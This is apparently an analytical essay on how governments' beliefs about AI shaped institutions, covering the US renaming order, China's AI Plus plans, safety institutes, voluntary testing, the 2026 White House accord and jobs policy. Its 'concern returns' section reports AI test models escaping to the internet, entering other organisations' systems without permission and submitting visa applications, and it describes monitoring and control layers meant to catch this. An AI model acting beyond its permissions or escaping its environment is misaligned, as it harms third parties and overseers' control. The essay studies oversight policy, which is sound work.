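Wiley expects the proposed definition to eventually affect the laws behind federal AI research and NIST's work on standards. If Congress replaced the current broad definition with one that covered only the most capable models, some of those programmes might lose their legal basis for working on ordinary software. But Congress may not cooperate. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, said it would reserve the term for models at or near superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

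The way the name was chosen also makes it doubtful that the order reflects a considered forecast. Trump proposed the name at the United Nations, then asked followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", and Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in the order. Trump signed the order about a week after the speech.

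The order's supporters could reply that it does express a belief, since it describes current systems as far beyond what the inventors of the term "artificial intelligence" imagined. There is no reason to doubt that Trump thinks AI is very important, but a belief that machines had surpassed the best human minds should have led to something more urgent than a change of name. Trump's June order on AI security, which still used the old name, changed what officials had to do more than the renaming did. Its Federal Register text gave them specific tasks and deadlines, including 30 days for the committee that oversees national security systems to make their cyber defence a priority.

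Politics explains the name at least as well. *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's description of it as a rebranding "amid calls to rein in its development". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced an accord with AI companies on the same day, and that the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them. The new name may also make opponents' proposals sound more extreme, though nothing shows that Trump intended this. Sanders and Casar had called for a ban on superintelligence six days earlier, and if "super intelligence" now means all AI, such a ban sounds as if it would cover even spam filters.

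Trump later called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", so an official's choice of term is now also a test of loyalty and an even weaker guide to what that official expects from AI. The task force Trump created in October is better evidence of concern among top officials, because its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

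### China's plans for an AI economy

Chinese planners have treated AI much as they treat other strategic industries, with output targets, national programmes and favoured companies. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan aimed to "accelerate the deep integration of AI with the economy, society and national defence", as quoted in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. It set output targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

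That November, the Ministry of Science and Technology opened an office to carry out the plan, with members from 15 government departments. It also chose Baidu to lead a national AI platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Giving private companies these public tasks let the state steer an industry it didn't own.

More recent policy concentrates on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" guidelines, which call for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning ministry, coordinates the work, and the Communist Party included AI Plus in its proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan. Chinese leaders appear to agree with the economists that an invention raises output only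 once much else is in place, but not that this must take decades. The targets may not speed up useful adoption, since a local official can install an AI system to meet a quota and never use it.

The Lowy article argues that this sense of mission gives Chinese institutions clear instructions, while Western governments that present AI mainly as a risk leave schools and hospitals unsure what they are allowed to do. It cites China's National Data Administration, founded in 2023, as an example of central direction and contrasts it with Australia, where several independent regulators share responsibility for data.

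Conversations with 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals support the claim about uncertainty, but the group is too small to show that the way governments describe AI slows adoption. The contrast also leaves out Chinese regulation. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules from the Cyberspace Administration, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. China's government wants both rapid adoption and tight control, and assigns them partly to different bodies.

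Beliefs about AI explain China's priorities better than they explain the form of its institutions. Five-year plans and the planning ministry are much older than the AI plan, and China also had industrial programmes for chips and electric cars. The Lowy article describes the national mission as a way to justify using central powers that the state already had. Beliefs about AI may not have led even to the National Data Administration, because Chinese leaders had declared data a factor of production, like land or labour, in 2020. So a Chinese leader who thought AI was about as important as electric cars would probably have used many of the same policy tools, with smaller targets.

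### Expertise for any timeline

Because nobody knows which view of AI's scale is right, Sarma and colleagues recommend institutions that would be useful under any of them. They think that, regardless of when transformative AI arrives, governments should invest in technical experts, the ability to test AI systems and track new capabilities, and forums for international coordination. They contrast these investments with policies that make sense only if powerful AI is close, such as strict near-term safety requirements, or only if it isn't, such as waiting to see what happens to jobs.

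They argue, in part, that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. A government that prepares in the 2020s for transformative AI that arrives in 2050 will have paid early for staff who were useful anyway, while one that is unprepared when it arrives in the early 2030s may face dangerous systems without anyone able to assess them. Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing arguments that money for unlikely scenarios isn't available for present problems, that early rules can favour large companies over small ones, and that the threat of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending.

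In a hypothetical example, a testing team costs 100 million a year and needs three years to become competent. One government starts building its team now, and another waits two years for better evidence.

- If the first dangerous model appears in four years, the first government's team has been ready for a year, and the second government's team needs another year.
- If it appears in 20 years, both teams are ready, and the second government has saved 200 million.

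If being ready in the early case is worth 10 billion, starting now pays off for anyone who gives that case a probability above 2% (200 million ÷ 10 billion). This covers most opinions about AI, but someone nearly certain that change will be slow could reasonably wait, so "whatever one believes" is too strong. And if the dangerous model appears in two years, neither team is ready. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposals would come too late if the shortest forecasts are right.

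Another weakness of waiting for clear evidence is that governments may not respond to it when it comes. AI systems have passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests that researchers designed to stay difficult for years, but Sarma and colleagues observe that none of these milestones led to a dramatic change in policy.

Experience in Britain and the United States mostly supports investing early. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, credit three years of work under Conservative and Labour governments with giving Britain more weight in international discussions of AI. They add that the AI Security Institute got early access to an American company's most powerful models because it was trusted. The American testing office survived a change to a president with very different views. Leaders who disagreed about the danger of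 AI all found some use for people who could measure what it can do. But both countries are wealthy and have many AI researchers, and a smaller state might get more from sharing a team with its neighbours.

Deciding what the experts should know is harder. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government mostly needs people in hospitals, banks and transport agencies who can tell whether a particular product works safely. If superintelligence is near, it needs people who can test unreleased models for dangerous abilities. Both jobs share some skills, but a government with money for only 50 specialists has to choose where they work, and its choice will depend on how much change it expects from AI.

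The argument is also weaker for equipment than for people. Sarma and colleagues want investment in computing infrastructure to continue regardless of timelines, partly because the infrastructure takes years to build. But chips lose value quickly, and a country that bought many of them for a transformation in 2050 would have to replace them several times before then. Expertise needs upkeep too. Leading tests of AI often become too easy within two years of their release, so a government that hired a good team but stopped funding new tests would soon learn little from the ones it had.

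## Institutions built on the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe

The testing teams in London and Washington date from 2023, when, within a few months, national leaders began to voice fears about AI that had circulated among researchers. In May, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 26 October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, read that sentence in a speech and announced an AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute within a week.

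### From warnings to offices

The belief behind the institute, as Sunak described it, was that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that the consequences would be very serious if it did. By this reasoning, even a small chance of catastrophe could justify funding an agency.

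Sunak did not think the risk justified a law yet. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand. But he also said that companies should not "mark their own homework". Someone with these views would want roughly what Britain got, an institute that tests models but cannot block them.

That fit doesn't show that the belief came first. When ministers announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, they stressed British capability in large AI models at least as much as safety. In June they appointed as its chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had called for a slower race towards "God-like AI" in a *Financial Times* essay two months earlier. By the autumn the taskforce was concentrating on the dangerous abilities of AI models, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, still under Hogarth.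 This shift after his appointment is what we would expect if people carry their beliefs into government.

But ministers may have chosen Hogarth because they had already changed their minds. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in late May, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". If the companies helped convince the government that AI could cause a catastrophe, beliefs and industry influence are hard to separate as explanations. Sunak also wanted prestige for Britain, and that summer he said he hoped to make it "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

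American leaders voiced broader worries. Bruce Reed, then President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that fake images and cloned voices had alarmed the president, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain had given him more to worry about. Vice President Kamala Harris, announcing the American institute in London on 1 November, asked whether it was not "existential for him" when a pensioner lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

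The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had advised Biden on economic policy. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became its head of AI safety in April 2024. In 2023 he had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. The institute was already five months old when he joined, so his fears cannot explain its founding, though they may have influenced what it tested.

### The institutes that followed

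At the Seoul summit in May 2024, other governments agreed to set up their own institutes and link them in a network.

| Country | Founded | Location | Announced resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Science ministry; the prime minister's office since July 2026 | £100 million at the start; over 100 technical staff by 2025 |
| United States | November 2023 | Standards agency in the Commerce Department | $10 million in early 2024 |
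| Japan | February 2024 | Government agency for promoting information technology | About 23 people |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year |
| South Korea | November 2024 | State electronics research institute | 10–20 billion won a year; at least 30 people |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry ministry, with a research institute as partner | C$50 million over five years |
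| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | A$29.9 million over four years |

All of these bodies do research, evaluate AI systems or write guidance on evaluating them, and none can order a company to hold back a model. At rough 2024 exchange rates, the Australian, Canadian, Singaporean and South Korean bodies each get between $5 million and $15 million a year, and the American allocation falls in the same range. The British sum was worth about $125 million. Even spread over four years, that would be twice the most that South Korea planned to spend in a year.

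Imitation is a simpler explanation for these budgets than fear of catastrophe, which would require governments in five very different countries to have been afraid to about the same degree. South Korea and Canada opened their institutes in November 2024, the month the network first met. Kenya agreed to join without giving any details of an institute. For a few million dollars, a government could take part in international discussions of the technology, which would be worthwhile even for a minister who thought catastrophe very unlikely.

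Existing bodies also shaped the new institutes. Singapore's is a renamed university centre for digital trust, founded in 2022. Japan's has a council, a steering committee and a secretariat with six teams of about four people each, a structure that suggests its main job is to coordinate other agencies. South Korea placed its institute inside a research organisation but later gave it a legal basis in the country's AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Most of the other institutes have no such legal basis. The ministry, not the institute, enforces the South Korean law.

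India came closest to building an institute around what industry would accept. In October 2024 its technology ministry consulted Meta, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, along with universities and a few civil society groups, and moved the planned institute's focus from regulation to setting standards and identifying risks. The initial budget was up to 200 million rupees (a little over $2 million). The ministry may have changed the focus because a new body with that budget could have done very little regulating, rather than to satisfy industry.

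### Consent and compulsion

The European Union's AI Office, which opened in 2024 inside the European Commission's technology department, belongs to the same international network but has very different powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand information, evaluate general-purpose models itself, require changes if it finds a serious risk, and seek fines, which could reach €1.5 billion for a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff, though they also have to promote European AI and do other work under the Act.

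European officials created this office under the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 as a product safety law, mainly for uses such as hiring and medical devices. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice from 2025 lists loss of control and help with biological weapons among the risks to assess. Legislators thus acted on the belief in extreme danger by extending an existing proposal, and its system of fines also covers the added duties.

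Each design makes sense under different assumptions about the danger. Testing by agreement makes sense if ignorance is the main problem and a developer who learns of a serious flaw will want to fix it. In one case, the British institute reportedly found several weaknesses in a model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before release. Legal duties make sense if at least one important developer will cooperate only if it has to. The European design also requires officials to tell in advance which models are dangerous. Computing power is a crude guide, because better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less of it.

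Voluntary testing creates a selection problem that can't be seen from the number of tests. As a hypothetical example, suppose a group of careful developers and a group of careless ones each release ten models in a year. Of the careful group's models, 5% are dangerous, compared with 20% of the careless group's. The careful developers agree to testing 90% of the time, and the careless ones 30% of the time.

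| | Models released | Models tested | Dangerous models expected | Dangerous models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developers | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Careless developers | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 2.5 | 1.05 |

The institute tests 60% of the models but only 42% of the dangerous ones, even if developers don't base their refusals on what they know about a particular model. The 42% figure would be lower if developers withheld the models that worried them most.

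The British institute's work depends heavily on whether companies give it access to their models. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that many developers had not let it test their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common procedures. By February 2026 the institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models early, but Anthropic was reported in September 2026 to have withheld a model from it.

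A company can have legitimate reasons for holding a model back, such as security or a dispute over terms, and one refusal would not mean the arrangement had collapsed. It matters mainly because Anthropic was among the institute's closest partners. British officials had no legal power to demand access, so they could only try to persuade the company. In that situation, the AI Office could demand information if the company offered the model in Europe. It would have more difficulty with a model used only internally or only in America, and a loss of control could begin with such a model.

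### When the beliefs changed

By 2025, the institutions created in 2023 had passed to governments that worried less about catastrophe, or at least talked about it less. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office. In February his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and the administration cancelled plans for staff of the American AI Safety Institute to attend. Three days after Vance spoke, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

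Kyle said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. He said its work "won't change", and Hogarth said security had been the focus from the start. They were mostly right. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, which is much closer to Sunak's extreme case than to fraud. It also kept studying subjects with no obvious link to security. In December it reported that nearly a tenth of people in Britain used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week.

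The timing suggests that Kyle chose the new name at least partly for an American audience. A government that wanted investment and good relations with Washington had reason to do so whatever it thought about catastrophe. Other governments made a similar change in December 2025, when the international network dropped "Safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

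The change in Washington went further. Kelly left in February 2025, four months before the institute was renamed. *Wired* reported in March that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the work it expected of the institute's outside partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name in June, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security.

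The institute nevertheless kept testing AI systems after it was renamed. It had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and in September 2025 both companies described weaknesses that American and British government testers had found in their systems. That month the office also published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Rivalry with China gave the office a new purpose, which the new administration found more convincing than the original one.

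Funding followed policymakers' beliefs less closely than the institutes' names did. The American institute was already short of money under Biden, who took the danger seriously and asked for more, but Congress cut its funding further. Its small size under Trump is therefore poor evidence that policymakers' beliefs changed.

The voluntary part of Biden's policy outlasted the compulsory part. His order had required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that requirement lost its basis when Trump revoked the order. The institute, which relied on voluntary cooperation, survived. Companies and security officials both found its testers useful, whether or not they shared the fears of 2023. This supports the view that an institution outlasts the belief behind it when it finds new supporters, but it also suggests that institutions are most likely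 to survive if they place few requirements on industry.

### The dispute over present harms

Both governments pushed bias aside in 2025, as some critics had feared. In March 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that talk of hypothetical future dangers ignores the harm that AI already does, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Ministers have limited time and few specialists want to work for the state, so on this view work on extinction takes time away from helping people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit. Companies may welcome the distraction, because rules about hiring software would cost them money today, unlike rules about superintelligence.

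The best evidence for this objection comes from Britain, where Kyle treated bias and serious risks as alternatives and chose the serious risks. The American case fits less well, because Lutnick and Trump disliked work on fairness for political reasons and would very probably have stopped it even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the objection in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but weaker evidence about governments, because a ministry has a fixed number of staff to divide between the two kinds of risk.

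The institutes seem unlikely to divert much money from work on present harms, because most receive so little. If Canada had spent its institute's C$10 million a year on protecting people from unfair algorithms instead, it would have made little difference. Governments founded these bodies partly out of fear of extreme harms, but much of their work also addresses present ones. At its first meeting, the international network announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, and the British institute has found that training a chatbot to persuade people on political issues also makes it less accurate.

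An institute with a mandate to test what AI models can do won't necessarily notice harms such as wrongly refused benefits, which usually depend on how an office uses a model. The EU covers both kinds of risk in a single law, which places duties on developers of powerful models and separate duties on organisations that use AI in sensitive decisions. This shows that a government can address both, though the EU started with present harms and added extreme ones later. Nobody has yet shown that a country that starts with catastrophic risks would go on to address present harms.

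### The concern returns

The American government took a renewed interest in controlling AI in 2026, after the arrival of Claude Mythos and a series of accidents in testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. On 29 September, the day he changed the official name of AI, Trump signed a two-page accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, but not with Microsoft or Amazon.

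The accord asks developers of frontier models to set up four layers of control.

1. Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
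3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

Banks organise their risk management in a similar way. The scheme treats a model escaping its developer's control as a serious possibility, which is remarkable for an administration that had spent 2025 playing down safety. But no layer requires a public official to see anything, and the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too strict.

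Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord's text leaves open the possibility that it may one day make sense to turn the measures into law. Calls for tighter limits on AI were growing at the time of the signing, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The companies therefore had something to gain from signing even if they would have adopted the same controls anyway, because a voluntary promise can make a law look unnecessary.

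Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. In a post quoted by the Associated Press, he said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", and that it would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Its early work has focused more on danger than that purpose suggests. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that the group first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The group's leaders then warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated.

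The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael of the Pentagon, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. According to the White House, Stan adds, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

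On 3 December the task force's leaders and the six signatories agreed on the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the companies must hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies also set themselves January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The deadlines make the accord easier to judge, because anyone can check in January whether the six have named their auditors, but they don't add a penalty for a company that has not.

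When Burnham announced a cabinet committee in Britain on 30 November, the reason he gave was the danger of losing control, which is much closer to Sunak's extreme case than anything in the American documents. The evidence he read out came from the AI Security Institute, so an institution that one prime minister had founded on a belief helped to pass that belief on to another. This is how an idea embedded in an institution should work. It also complicates any account in which beliefs simply come before institutions, since without the institute Burnham might have been less worried, or less able to say why.

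A cabinet committee can make decisions that bind every minister, but it lasts only as long as the prime minister wants it. Britain's National Security Council, also a cabinet committee, has existed for most of the time since 2010, but Liz Truss replaced it within days of taking office in 2022, and Rishi Sunak restored it weeks later.

| Arrangement | Can it compel companies? | What would end it | A lasting institution? |
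|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Companies stop complying | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | A decision by the president, or the end of its task | Not yet |
| British cabinet committee | No | A decision by the prime minister | Not yet |
| British and American testing offices | No | A decision by ministers or the Commerce Department | Yes, judging by three years of survival |
| EU AI Office and AI Act | Yes | New European legislation | Yes |

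The June order on AI security may have a more lasting effect in the United States than the accord. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity among the order's measures, along with the classified tests. Officials who share information about attacks every week build contacts and routines that a successor might want to keep, though a future president could revoke this order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

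Self-regulation could still lead to a more permanent institution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argued in July that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. One of its three contributors, Elham Tabassi, was the American safety institute's first chief technology officer. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. Brokers fund it, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI version would suit an administration that dislikes regulation and companies that want to avoid differing state laws.

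Vinh Nguyen, another contributor and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, returned to the subject after the accord. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he argues that self-regulation can work but needs the government's involvement to secure safety and public trust. FINRA's history supports the need for government involvement. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so a firm that dislikes the inspectors cannot simply leave, as a signatory of the White House accord can.

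## Institutions built on beliefs about jobs

Fear of catastrophe led governments to create new offices because, before 2023, almost none employed people who could test an AI model for dangerous abilities. In most rich countries, a minister who expects AI to destroy jobs could instead give more money to labour ministries, employment services and unemployment insurance, which have existed for decades. Several governments have still created new bodies to deal with AI's effects on jobs, mostly to collect data and organise training.

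### Four beliefs about jobs

Officials who say that AI will transform work may expect any of four quite different things.

| Belief | Who would need help | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| AI mainly raises workers' output | Workers who can't use it yet | Short courses in AI skills |
| AI shifts work between occupations | People whose skills lose value | Job matching and longer retraining |
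| AI removes entry-level or clerical jobs | Young people seeking a first job, and clerks who must accept lower pay | Apprenticeships, hiring subsidies and wage insurance |
| AI replaces most human labour | Nearly everyone who lives on wages | Taxes that rely less on wages, and income support without a work requirement |

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a lower-paid one. The United States used to offer it to some workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to imports. It covered half the lost wages, up to $10,000 over two years. It never covered people who lost their jobs to machines, and Congress let the wider programme it belonged to lapse for new applicants in 2022.

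The belief that AI will replace most labour implies far higher costs. In a hypothetical country with 30 million workers, if AI pushes 1% of them into jobs that pay 8,000 a year less, wage insurance that covers half the loss costs 1.2 billion a year. If AI leaves 40% without work and each receives 15,000, the state spends 180 billion and also loses the income tax those 12 million people used to pay. A government has to rethink taxation only if it expects something like the second case.

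A minister might also expect AI to raise output for five years and then replace workers on a large scale. This minister would start with training, so their first policies would look the same as those of a minister who expected only higher output.

### Observatories, hubs and units

Germany's labour ministry opened its AI observatory in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The OECD's *Observatory for AI in Work and Society* (2025) lists it as active and non-binding. Its staff study how AI affects productivity, job quality, skills and inequality, and are supposed to spot early where new policy is needed. The belief behind it isn't especially gloomy, since a country short of workers has good reason to see AI as help. The Bundestag's *Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgemeinschaft* (2025), a government answer to questions from members of parliament, quotes federal budget text that justifies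 the ministry's work on digital change partly by Germany's shortage of skilled workers.

The same answer describes demonstration studios in Munich and Stuttgart and two vehicles that take AI exhibits to smaller companies. In 2023 and 2024 they held 250 events and reached more than 2,300 firms. That is a small share of Germany's more than 3 million firms, and the attendance figures don't measure whether anyone's work improved. The members of parliament asked about experts, events and laws, but not about the observatory's budget.

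Britain followed in January 2026 with an AI and the Future of Work Unit in the science and technology department. A year earlier, a research project led by the economist Christopher Pissarides had recommended such a unit at the centre of government. The Institute for the Future of Work, which hosted the project, claims some of the credit in *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026). The institute has an interest in saying so, but its claim is plausible because the project's former programme director joined the unit's expert panel.

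The unit's mandate soon changed. According to Civil Service World's *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, wanted it to "bring together action across government" as well as supply analysis. In June the government absorbed it into a new AI Economics Institute, run jointly with the Treasury and chaired by Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) states that the institute is "not a policy-setting body". On paper, a unit meant to coordinate help for workers became part of a body that supplies evidence, although the unit's existing programme continued. Six weeks later Burnham broke up the science and technology department, one of the two departments behind the institute. He also created a Minister for the Future of Work, who may take over some of the coordination.

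The American version is less advanced. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. In April 2026 Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said the hub would open in "the coming months" (FedScoop, *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*, 2026). The US Department of Labor's *AI workforce hub* page names 41 founding partners but still describes the hub's work in the future tense.

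The hub depends on data that companies choose to share. A Senate bill would write the hub into law, let the department hire AI experts, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Senators from both parties sponsored the bill, but it was still a proposal when a subcommittee discussed it in July. New York State has asked employers about automation in its layoff notices since March 2025. An employer who answers yes gains nothing and risks bad publicity, so the answers probably understate AI's role.

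Uncertainty explains these bodies better than any of the four beliefs does. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* points out that some economists expect only modest effects in the near term, while several leading AI developers warn of large ones within one to five years. The American plan calls for scenarios covering "a range of potential AI impact levels", and Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* records a British minister telling Parliament that the government was preparing for "a range of possible futures". Monitoring is a reasonable first step for policymakers who can't choose between the four beliefs. It is also cheap and offends nobody, so a government that doesn't care much about the subject might do the same.

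Sarma and colleagues make a reasonable case that governments can wait to adjust workforce policy until they observe effects on the labor market, though they want safety measures to respond to what AI can do. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues instead that uncertainty doesn't justify withholding policies that could help workers now. Whether governments can afford to wait depends largely on how long a policy takes to set up. A ministry can extend unemployment payments within weeks if it already has a working system, but a new wage insurance scheme needs a law, a budget and staff who can check claims.

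Industry has more influence over these bodies than their official status suggests, because companies hold much of the best data. More than 20 large employers have agreed to tell the British institute how they use AI, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to work closely with it. The American hub's partners include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So companies that sell AI will help decide which figures officials see when they judge whether AI is destroying jobs.

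Policy legacy also explains part of the British institute's design. The government says the institute follows the model of the AI Security Institute, with outside specialists and some autonomy inside the state. That legacy came from the fear of catastrophe, not from earlier labour policy.

### Training

Most of the practical help is training. Britain wants to teach AI skills to 10 million workers by 2030 and had delivered more than a million courses by early 2026. Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind advises Government's new AI and Future of Work Unit* describes a £27 million scheme that offers adults free courses, some lasting about 20 minutes. Even if all the money went on courses, it would come to £2.70 for each of the 10 million workers, though other organisations also develop the material.

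Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative* reports a US proposal to spend up to $224 million on as many as 56 state and territory hubs for AI education, or $4 million each. The Labor Department also published an AI literacy framework in February 2026, which sets no new rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Agency Pushes Employers to Better Train Workers on AI Use* (2026).

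Short courses make sense if AI mainly raises output, but they would do very little for translators whose whole occupation is shrinking. Governments may have chosen these courses because they expect AI to raise output, but also because training is popular, as the survey of American local officials showed.

### China's attempt to control the pace

Chinese officials have gone furthest in suggesting that companies should sometimes hold AI back to protect jobs. But at first, in March 2026, the labour minister, Wang Xiaoping, spoke mainly of using AI to create jobs and improve traditional ones, according to *China to leverage AI in push to boost job creation, upgrade* (Cheng, 2026).

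In June the State Council published its employment plan for 2026–30, *实施就业优先战略"十五五"规划* (2026). The plan tells officials to be cautious about policies that would clearly reduce employment, and to consider jobs when they assess major projects. Local governments may set up reserve funds for employment risks if they can afford to. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority* stresses that little of this was in place yet, since much of the plan only tells officials to research or explore new systems.

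More detailed guidelines followed on 23 October. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists 18 tasks in six areas, from new AI occupations to early warning of job losses. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), officials should favour AI where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous, and manage its "scope, pace, and intensity" in labour-intensive industries. The guidelines encourage but do not require companies to warn employees before introducing AI on a large scale.

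These instructions conflict with the adoption targets of the AI Plus policy. Local officials can measure adoption, but nobody has quantified the right pace for a garment factory. If superiors judge officials by measurable results, the officials will probably prioritize adoption.

China spends far more on employment than Britain or the United States has announced for AI training, but it uses long-standing tools for a weak economy, and little of the money is a response to AI. China Daily reports that in 2025 the labour ministry cut employers' unemployment insurance premiums by 187.2 billion yuan, about $26 billion, and paid another 33.6 billion yuan to stabilise jobs.

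### Benefits, taxes and employment law

No national government discussed in this section appears to have created a tax or benefit specifically for people who lose work to AI. The closest measures cover economic change in general, or give workers a say in how employers use AI.

Germany has two such institutions. Since 2021, a works council (the elected body that represents a company's staff) can call in an outside expert on AI without having to prove it needs one. Since April 2024, the state has paid workers whose jobs are threatened by structural change 60% of the net wages they lose while retraining with their employer, or 67% if they have children. Digitalisation was one reason for the allowance, but so was the move to electric cars.

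Singapore had long resisted paying the unemployed, so its change in benefits is more noticeable. Since April 2025, low- and middle-income workers who lose their jobs have been able to receive up to S$6,000 over six months if they look for work or train. Citizens over 40 can also get up to S$3,000 a month during a long full-time course. Ministers presented these payments mainly as a response to a more volatile economy, so the payments are only weak evidence of a belief about AI.

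China's October guidelines mention social security and income distribution, but their concrete promise to workers who lose jobs to AI is to pay existing unemployment benefits in full and on time to those who qualify. The June plan would extend unemployment insurance to 6 million more people by 2030, according to Caixin Global (2026). About 245 million already have it, so this is an increase of roughly 2%. A state that expected AI to replace most labour would surely plan something larger.

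### The same figures, read differently

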